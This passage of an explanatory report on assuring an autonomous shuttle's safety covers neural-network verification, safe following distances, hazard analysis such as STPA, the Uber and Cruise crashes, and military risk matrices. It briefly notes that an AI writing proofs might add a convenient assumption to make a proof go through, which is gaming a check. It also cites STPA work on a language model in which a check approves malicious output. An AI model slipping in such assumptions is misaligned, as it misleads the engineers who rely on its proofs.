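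Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. One tool reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, but the organisers faulted ten of its answers on other problems. The designers of the transformer problems warn that a tool that wrongly reports proofs might go unnoticed on them, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also model exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

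Some methods for larger models do not provide strict proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next word when its input values change very slightly. The method multiplies its calculated error margin by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampling found no false certificates in 150 checks, but sampling cannot rule them out.

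### A safe following distance

Proof is more useful for the rules by which a vehicle drives. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The authors worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. One rule sets the smallest safe gap d between a car and the one ahead:

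d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. If the object ahead is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the shuttle's stopping distance.

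Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.125 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres.

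The proof has to show that the cars do not touch at any moment, of which there are infinitely many. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and only those two moments need checking.

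Induction extends this to a drive of any length. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap falls to the limit, the car responds as the rule requires, and by the first part of the proof it either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. If it stops, it may not move again until the gap is safe. The same reasoning then applies the next time the gap falls to the limit, so no number of such episodes leads to a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane.

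If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe gap becomes 58.8 metres, but the car's software still keeps a gap of 40.4 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s, or about 38 km/h. The theorem is still valid, but its assumption that the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² is now false.

Rain would usually reduce the front car's braking too. If that car could brake at only 6 m/s², a gap of 50.4 metres would be enough, which is still 10 metres more than the software keeps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, but the car then has to determine how slippery the road is.

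Cautious assumptions make the theorem apply more often, but they also make the car less useful. If the rear car assumes that the one ahead could stop instantly, it has to leave a gap of 65.4 metres, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values used in the proof, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The rules are also meant only to ensure that a car following them never causes a crash. They cannot prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. A campus would probably want its shuttle to avoid injuring students even when they are at fault.

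### Gaps between the model and the street

Leahy and colleagues use the requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian to show how a simple-sounding rule combines what the sensors perceive, what the planner decides and what the brakes do. Engineers can verify the decision and the braking, but they still have no complete specification of "pedestrian" to check the perception network against.

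One way around this is to define safety for the whole vehicle, using the actual positions of the shuttle and the people. The proof then needs a model of how a street scene becomes an image. In some of the 2026 competition problems, this model is a neural network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen value over a small range of distances and surroundings. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found violations in 12. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only pictures that the first network can generate. If that network never learned to generate pictures of steam, the proofs would not apply when steam comes out of the heating vent.

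Sensors can also give wrong readings while the software works correctly. With the cracked wheel-speed sensor described earlier, even a planner proved correct would brake too late. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately from planning, and rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could then support a target of one death in a billion hours. This calculation depends on the kind of independence that Butler and Finelli found so hard to establish. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade a camera and a lidar at once.

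Hardware has other limits that a model may leave out. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for it, including where the gripper should touch and how hard. They checked the software by proof and monitored it while it ran. When they tested the arm on a physical rig, they found shortcomings in requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation.

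Other people's behaviour is harder still to model. A proof can cover every movement a pedestrian could make up to a stated speed, so it does not have to predict what they will do. At 25 km/h, the shuttle takes about 2.8 seconds to stop. In that time a person walking at 2 m/s covers 5.6 metres, and one running at 5 m/s covers 14 metres. To guarantee that it stops before anyone can reach its path, the shuttle would have to slow down whenever someone was close enough to reach the path in that time. If the engineers allow only for walking speed, the guarantee fails when a student runs to a lecture, but allowing for running speed will make the shuttle crawl through most of the campus.

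### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that AI developers should nevertheless make proof, or something close to it, central to safety. They proposed that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

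They argue against relying on tests mainly because test results carry over only if conditions in use resemble those in the test. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and an attacker may search for inputs that testers missed. For an autonomous car, they suggest a ranked set of driving rules, models of the traffic and weather it will meet, and a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules. Monitors would check during operation whether the assumptions still hold.

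Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. The shuttle's planner takes 36,000 steps an hour. With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee would hold for a whole hour with a probability of about 96.5 per cent. Reducing the chance of losing it to one in a billion per hour would require an ε of about 3 × 10^-14. Losing the guarantee does not always cause an accident, so this target may be stricter than necessary. But the engineers would still have to justify a figure for ε, and doing so by observation alone would again require more test hours than they have.

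They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because someone who reads "braking of at least 4 m/s²" can ask about rain, whereas someone who reads a record of successful test drives may not think to. However, stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

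*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that some of the proposed guarantees need science that does not exist, such as a way to predict how molecules will affect the human body. The speaker welcomes using AI to produce verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work. The speaker also argues that developers who limited themselves to verified tools could not compete with those building generally capable AI.

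The two sides are partly discussing different systems. Dalrymple and colleagues include modest examples, such as a proof that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, and they accept that models of people will be weaker than models of machines. The objection is strongest against guarantees about open environments, such as the shuttle's campus. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still listed unpredictable surroundings and black-box components among the main obstacles to verification. Sifakis holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates of around 10^-8 per hour.

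### Proofs written by AI

The amount of work needed to write proofs has long been a practical objection to using them, but it is falling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training AI systems to write formal proofs, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4. Users do not have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a much simpler program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to inspect.

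AI can write the verifiers as well. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, against 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers found none of its answers incorrect. But when most network verifiers report that a property holds, they do not yet produce a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

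If proofs took less work, the shuttle's engineers could redo the planner's proof after every update instead of doing it only once. They could also prove software that previously did not justify the effort, such as the code that controls the doors.

But a proof checker does not test whether the assumptions hold on the road. If the rear car in the earlier example could brake at 6 m/s² or more, a gap of 22 metres would be enough. An AI could prove that theorem as easily as the one for 40.4 metres, and the checker would accept both. Whether the brakes achieve 6 m/s² on wet leaves still has to be measured on a test track. An AI that struggles to prove a requirement might even add a convenient assumption, so someone has to read what it has proved. AI can help with this too, by suggesting specifications or finding cases in which two versions of a specification differ.

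### What engineers can prove about the shuttle

The table sets out what proof can contribute to each part of the shuttle, and what it leaves open.

| Part | What engineers can prove | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Door and start-up logic | The doors never open while the reported speed is above zero | Whether the speed sensor and the door lock work |
| Planner | It orders braking in time for every stationary object reported at 12 metres or more | Whether the report is correct and arrives in time |
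| Brakes | The control software carries out every braking order | How quickly the shuttle slows on ice, wet leaves or worn tyres |
| Perception network | Very small changes to particular pictures do not alter its answer | Whether it recognises people in all other pictures |
| People on the route | Nothing about what they will do | How fast they move, and whether they step out |

The proofs in the first three rows can rule out whole classes of software error, including rare ones that millions of simulated encounters might miss. They also let engineers spend their test hours on perception and the brakes' physical performance. The perception network benefits least from proof, even though the planner's proof depends on that network whenever a person crosses the road.

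The right-hand column is also incomplete, because it lists only the uncertainties someone has thought of. The planner's proof assumes a stationary object, so it does not cover a cyclist riding towards the shuttle. It also does not cover a standing passenger who falls when the shuttle brakes as specified.

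## Finding the hazards

The shuttle's engineers could extend the planner's proof to cover cyclists, or stage a crossing with a wardrobe, but each time they would cover only one more of endless possible situations. Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. The analyst asks how the shuttle could hurt someone and what must therefore never happen.

### Starting from the losses

Leveson and Thomas begin with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. The campus might name three: death or injury, property damage caused by the shuttle, and loss of the university's transport service. Among the 10^20 possible encounters, injuries happen in only a few ways, such as a collision, a fall inside the cabin or a closing door. An analyst who starts from these losses can work back to their causes and drop any finding that doesn't lead to one. A tester who lists encounters one at a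 time, such as "student with a wardrobe", has no comparable guide to what to list next.

People outside engineering can also check a list of losses. A university's disability office could not review a neural network, but it could point out that nobody had considered a wheelchair rolling off the ramp. A short list can still have gaps. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise's driverless taxis had repeatedly obstructed San Francisco's emergency crews. An analyst who thinks only of collisions will miss the harm that blocking a fire engine does to people nowhere near the taxi.

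### Methods that look for broken parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part, write down each way a part could fail, and trace the effects. The shuttle's wheel-speed sensor could read too low, too high or not at all. A low reading makes the planner brake too late, a high one makes it brake too early, and software can easily detect a missing one. FMEA is good at finding single parts that too much depends on. It is weaker at finding harm that requires two failures at once, because engineers usually consider failures one at a time.

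Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with the unwanted event at the top and ask what could cause it. They join the causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if all of them are needed. Suppose the shuttle has a simple backup that brakes when its own sensor detects anything close ahead. The shuttle then fails to brake for a person only if the perception component misses the person and the backup fails too. If the probability per encounter is 10^-3 for the miss and 10^-2 for the backup failure, and the two are independent, the probability of both is 10^-5.

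Now suppose that wet snow covers both sensors in one such encounter in 10,000. This shared cause joins the tree with an "or", and the probabilities of rare alternatives roughly add up:

10^-4 + 10^-5 = 1.1 × 10^-4

The result is 11 times the first estimate. If the shuttle has to brake for someone 20 times a day, the average time between failures drops from nearly 14 years to about 15 months. A backup ten times as reliable would hardly help, because the total would still be 1.01 × 10^-4. A heater that keeps snow off one of the sensors could lower the total far more.

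The calculation is only as good as the analyst's list of shared causes. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner whose battery manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system, so the system's valves could not move. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it simplistic to multiply the failure probabilities of two different perception systems, which may fail together as separately written programs do.

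Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, whenever conditions trigger a mistake in its design. This is a fair objection to using hardware failure rates for software, but it doesn't rule out fault trees, because an analyst can include "the software mistakes a person for a bicycle" in a tree without assigning it a probability.

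### STPA on the shuttle

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a control problem. Programs, people and organisations give commands that are supposed to keep the system within safe limits. The analyst looks for ways those commands could lead to harm, whether or not anything has broken.

The analyst first names the losses and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe the whole system. "Worn brake pads" does not qualify because it is a cause, and "the shuttle drives among students" does not qualify because it is the shuttle's job. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because it leaves out the detail the analyst needs to specify, and recommend combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, a condition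 that the design has to enforce.

| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H1: The shuttle is too close to a person or object to stop in time | It must always keep enough distance to stop |
| H2: The shuttle changes speed too sharply for standing passengers | It must change speed gently enough for them to keep their footing |
| H3: The shuttle or its doors move while a person is in the doorway or touching the outside | Both must stay still until the person is clear |
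| H4: Passengers cannot get out in an emergency | They must always have a way out |
| H5: The shuttle blocks an emergency vehicle | It must be able to clear the way |

The first two constraints conflict, because the surest way to avoid hitting a pedestrian may be to brake so hard that a passenger falls. The engineers have to resolve this in the design, for example by lowering the top speed or fitting seats. Constraints can also cover what happens after a hazard has occurred. For example, if the shuttle touches someone, it must detect the contact and stay where it is until somebody has checked.

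In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. At the top, the campus transport office sets the route and the speed limit and can suspend the service. Suppose a remote supervisor, one level below, watches video from the shuttle and can order it to stop or proceed. The planner controls the motor, the brakes and the doors. The wheel-speed sensor and the perception component send information up to the planner, the cameras send video up to the supervisor, and incident reports go up to the office.

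Each controller acts on a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. The planner's model might show that the doors are closed, the shuttle is standing still and the road is clear. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong, according to the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*.

The third step is to go through the commands and ask how each could cause a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities: the command is not given, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Here is the result for four of the shuttle's commands.

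| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (planner) | A person is in the path (H1) | The road is clear and passengers are standing (H2) | Too late to stop before reaching a person (H1) | Ends while the person is still in the path (H1) |
| Set off (planner) | An ambulance is waiting behind (H5) | A person is touching the shuttle (H3) | Before the doors have closed (H3) | Continues after a cyclist ahead slows down (H1) |
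| Open doors (planner) | Smoke is filling the cabin (H4) | The shuttle is moving (H3) | Too late for passengers to escape the smoke (H4) | Ends while someone is boarding (H3) |
| Proceed (supervisor) | The shuttle is waiting for steam to clear, with an ambulance behind (H5) | A person is hidden by the steam (H1) | After the scene on the video has changed (H1) | Still applies when the next object appears (H1) |

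An analyst can work through 16 entries far more easily than 10^20 encounters, although each entry represents a great many encounters. The analyst can also see when a cell is empty and ask whether it should be, but may still miss circumstances that belong in a cell.

### Harm without a failed part

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons someone or something might give a harmful command, or a good command might have no effect. These reasons can include broken parts, such as the cracked joint in the wheel-speed sensor. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) also lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

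Suppose the engineers added the supervisor's order to proceed because the shuttle kept stopping for steam from the heating vent, and that the order makes the planner disregard whatever object the shuttle has stopped for. The video reaches the supervisor two seconds late. It shows steam and an empty road, so the supervisor gives the order. In those two seconds, a person walking at 2 metres per second has covered 4 metres and is inside the cloud, directly in front of the shuttle. The planner disregards the cloud, and the shuttle sets off.

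No part has failed. The video delay is within its specification, the supervisor has followed the procedure, and the planner has carried out its order. An FMEA that considered only breakdowns would miss this hazard. The analyst finds it by asking why a careful supervisor might order the shuttle to proceed towards a person. One answer is that the supervisor's view of the road is out of date. The analyst therefore adds a constraint that the shuttle must not set off if anyone could have entered its path since the camera recorded what the supervisor saw. How to meet that constraint is a separate decision. The engineers could add a sensor that works through steam, or the campus could move the vent.

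The scenario is invented, but Leveson and Thomas describe a similar real one. A Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The people involved apparently did not know about a useful software feature that substituted a better-placed missile when the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

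In a milder case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them, and they blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Someone who examined only the car or only the ferry would have had little reason to expect this.

### How good the evidence for STPA is

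Leveson and Thomas claim that many evaluations have compared their method, STPA, with older ones, including FMEA and fault trees. In all of them, they say, STPA found every cause the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure. They also say it took much less time and money. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified the cause.

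The blind comparisons are the most persuasive, because the analysts could not work backwards from the accident. But Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach the method, give no figures with these claims, such as the number of systems, analysts or hours. The method may have won every comparison because it is very good, or because the people who used it were better trained or more motivated than those who filled in the FMEA tables. To settle this, researchers could give two equally experienced teams the same system and the same number of hours, then count the real causes and false leads each team found.

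Case studies offer some support. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have led to fixes preventing at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, though the incidents affected a computer service and did not involve injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These studies show that STPA can find important problems, but because they examined only one method, they can't show that an older one would have missed them.

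### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Two well-documented accidents are a useful test of what hazard analysis can catch. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and wrote in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

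The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

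The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had intended. False alarms were common enough that the engineers worried about the car braking or swerving violently for no reason, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

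Uber knew about the danger of people crossing in the middle of the block. Its operators were trained for such pedestrians and occasionally encountered them, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB therefore concluded that Uber had anticipated the risk but managed it inadequately. Uber seems to have lacked a connection between the people who knew about jaywalkers and the design of the software.

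An FMEA limited to broken parts would not have revealed that connection. A fault tree could have, if its analyst had put "the car hits a pedestrian" at the top and included both a wrong classification and an inattentive operator. But the analyst might well have treated the two as independent. The NTSB points out that the less often an automated system fails, the less carefully people monitor it, so improving a driving system can make its human backup less attentive. If the shuttle's backup were a person who looked away a third of the time, the probability of 10^-5 in the earlier tree would rise to more than 3 × 10^-4, even without snow.

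STPA leads the analyst to the one-second delay more directly, because one of its standard questions is what happens if braking comes too late. The analyst would then have to ask why the operator might not brake either, which points to the missing alert and the phone. With hindsight, it is easy to pick the right question out of a long table.

The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber disabled it while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. This removed the conflict between the two systems, but Uber did not fully replace what Volvo's system did. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the woman in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

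Better analysis might not have been enough, because Uber's test division had nobody whose main job was to act on it. The division had no safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field. About five months before the crash, the division had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Afterwards, Uber changed the software to account for jaywalkers and to keep its record of an object's movements, and phased out the braking delay. It also kept Volvo's system switched on and put a second operator back in the car.

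### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody on board. The taxi also hit her, stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise paid a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and Koopman reconstructed the accident from their reports. Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

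The taxi's collision detection system misclassified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had designed the software to pull the taxi out of traffic after many kinds of collision, and it began to do so about a twentieth of a second after the taxi stopped. The taxi reached 7.7 mph, then stopped again because the woman's legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Without the slip, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

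Pulling over was meant to make the aftermath of a crash safer, but STPA examines it for hazards like any other command. If the taxi does not pull over, it may block traffic or cause a second crash. If it pulls over with a person underneath, it injures them further. If it pulls over immediately, remote staff have no time to look at the video first. If the maneuver lasts longer than necessary, the injuries get worse. The last three cases apply to what happened that night.

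According to Koopman, people at Cruise used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when asked whether the car could have kept track of a pedestrian in such a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included a person thrown under the wheels. The scenario seems far-fetched as an entry in a list of situations, but an analyst can forbid the outcome without foreseeing how it comes about. H3 in the shuttle's table rules out moving while a person is touching the vehicle, however they came to be there, and an analyst could easily write it while thinking about doors.

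This constraint is much harder to meet than to write. The taxi's body hid the woman from its lidar, so more sensors might be needed underneath. A cheaper option would be to keep the taxi still after any collision that might have involved a person, until someone had checked. Cruise's remote staff connected to the video within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving. Waiting for a check would mean that taxis blocked the road more often after minor bumps.

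The accident also involved a more familiar hazard. As the woman first crossed the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and even then it could have avoided touching her by braking at once.

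The investigators left safety engineering out of their scope, so their reports do not show whether Cruise's analysts had missed the hazard of moving with a person underneath or had identified it and handled it badly. Cruise recalled the software, and the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 950 affected units. California had suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that the state regulator acted partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the day after the accident. An analysis that included the company and its regulator in the control structure would also have identified this problem, as information that did not reach the people who needed it.

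### Does hazard analysis scale?

Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that traditional risk analysis does not scale to autonomous systems. The traditional methods, which they say include fault trees and STPA, rely on engineers identifying every cause of risk and designing a protection against each one before release. They accept that this has worked for aircraft and factories. But an autonomous car has to deal with people, animals and weather, and they think the number of combinations makes the approach impractical except for simple risks such as electrical and mechanical failures.

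One study lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. An analyst could review them all in a few weeks. But if hazards can combine, there are also 15,400 pairs and 893,200 triples to consider, so hazard analysis seems to face the same combinatorial explosion as testing.

The objection applies most to the last step of STPA, the search for causes, and much less to the earlier steps, because the number of hazards does not grow with the number of situations. If the campus opens a new crossing, the shuttle still has five hazards, although each now has more possible causes. An analyst who has found only some of the causes can still write a constraint that covers the rest, as H3 covers the accident in San Francisco.

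Sifakis and Harel would rely more on a trusted monitor that watches the system as it runs and hands control to a simpler system when something goes wrong. This spares engineers from predicting every cause, but they still need a list of hazards for the monitor to watch for. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that fault tolerance in general depends on well-defined safety requirements. A monitor on the Cruise taxi would have prevented the dragging only if someone had decided that the car must not move with a person underneath, and had given the monitor a way to detect a person there.

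Bloomfield and Rushby also think analysts can anticipate the hazards of an AI system with a specific function by considering what it does and where. Their view supports using hazard analysis for a shuttle on a fixed route, although they were not answering Sifakis and Harel. Sifakis and Harel themselves say driving becomes far more predictable inside a restricted area. A general-purpose system such as a large language model is much harder to analyze, because the analyst would have to consider every task people might give it and every setting in which they might use it.

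Mylius shows how to make that case more manageable by analysing a single use of a model and a single kind of loss, the theft of a company's confidential code. Companies that build the most advanced models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but none describes a systematic method in detail. STPA added questions about the people and software around the model, such as whether staff might shut the model down too late or a check might approve a malicious output. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, though a worked example cannot establish how often they would miss them.

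Analysts' time also limits scale, and language models could help. Mylius suggests that a systematic method lets models do a larger share of the work because it breaks the analysis into many small, similar questions. A model could draft the shuttle's table in minutes and propose dozens of causes for each entry. This is a proposal, not a measured result. Testing it would require counting how many of the model's causes were real, how many real causes it missed, and how long experts spent separating the real causes from the false ones. The time experts spend matters because checking a list of 2,000 plausible causes could take longer than writing a list of 50.

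None of these replies deals fully with hazards that arise between separately designed systems. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four autonomous cars that reach a four-way stop together and wait for one another indefinitely, each obeying the right-of-way rule. STPA can handle this if an analyst puts all four cars in the same control structure. But if the cars come from four manufacturers, each manufacturer will probably have analysed only its own car.

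## Rating the risk and deciding whether to accept it

The shuttle's engineers cannot remove every cause of its five hazards, so someone has to rate the risk of each and decide whether to run the shuttle anyway. The US military rates risks on a matrix, carmakers use a score that determines how rigorously they must develop a function, and aviation authorities set a numerical limit. All three have to deal with software whose failure rate nobody can measure.

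### The military matrix

Under the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, analysts first rate how bad an accident the hazard could cause. A catastrophic accident could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or do $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible.

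Analysts then estimate how likely the accident is. The standard defines probability levels in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", and an appendix gives example figures. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Probability (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10^-1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
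| Probable (10^-2 to 10^-1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (10^-3 to 10^-2) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (10^-6 to 10^-3) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 10^-6) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Training, warnings and protective equipment never justify this rating. A hazard that could kill someone is therefore rated at least Medium until engineers remove it.

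The risk level determines who may accept the risk, and that person must do so before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. Under the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on engineering military systems, *DoDI 5000.88*, a service's acquisition executive accepts High risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. A representative of the users must also agree to High and Serious risks. If later accidents show that a risk is greater than the analysts thought, someone has to accept it again.

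Organisations can adapt the matrix with formal approval. One U.S. Air Force test centre labels both Medium and Low risks "Low" and lets a squadron commander or director approve them. A hazard that might kill someone can be rated "Low" there if its probability is below one in a million.

### One hazard, three ratings

The shuttle's first hazard is being too close to a person to stop in time. In the earlier fault tree, wet snow and other causes made the shuttle fail to brake for someone about once every 15 months, or eight times in its ten-year life. Suppose nine in ten people step aside, and one in 20 collisions at this speed is fatal. The expected number of deaths over the shuttle's life is then 8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04. The accident is catastrophic and probable, so the risk is High.

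The rating depends on the unit of exposure. The standard's appendix allows analysts to express probability per item lifetime, flight hour or mile, among other units. If the shuttle runs ten hours a day, 0.04 deaths in ten years is about 1.1 × 10^-6 per hour, which makes the accident remote and the risk Serious. If it travels 100 miles a day, the same figure is 1.1 × 10^-7 per mile, which makes the accident improbable and the risk Medium. The shuttle is equally dangerous whichever unit is used, but under the per-mile rating the program manager could accept the risk alone.

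The Department of Defense requires each program to document its numerical definitions, so a reviewer can notice the choice of unit. The standard's verbal definitions refer to the life of an item, which supports the High rating. But a reviewer who sees only the word "Medium" cannot tell that a different unit would have sent the decision two levels higher.

### How the military rates software

The Department of Defense has analysts combine the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has. This gives an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of checking. The department does not ask analysts to estimate how often a software function will fail, because it considers such a probability "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data.

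| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it only informs decisions, and nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
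| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For index 1, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and index 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing. The shuttle's planner has index 1 because a mistake could kill someone. Adding the simple backup that brakes for close objects would make the planner semi-autonomous, but its index would still be 1.

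If a program skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then has to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. The rule is sensible because it stops a program from treating software as safe just because nobody has examined it.

Here, analysis most clearly replaces a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli's calculations show why the military needs a substitute, but the index does not provide a failure rate. Nobody has established how much less often software fails after the checks for index 1 than after those for index 3. The checks also mainly increase confidence that the software meets its specification. The Airbus that ran off the runway at Warsaw had software that met its specification.

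The method suits the shuttle's planner better than its perception network, because an engineer who reads the network's code will find only a long series of multiplications. The standard dates from 2012 and gives no guidance on such components. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a Pentagon presentation, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or replace it with civilian standards.

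Khlaaf nevertheless recommends the standard as a basis for assessing AI, because it covers whole systems. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model produces biased text that harms particular groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", with a probability between 10^-3 and 10^-1, but gives no unit of exposure. If the probability is per response, a model that gives a million responses a day would cause harm at least 1,000 times a day, which is too often to call occasional.

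### The car industry's ratings

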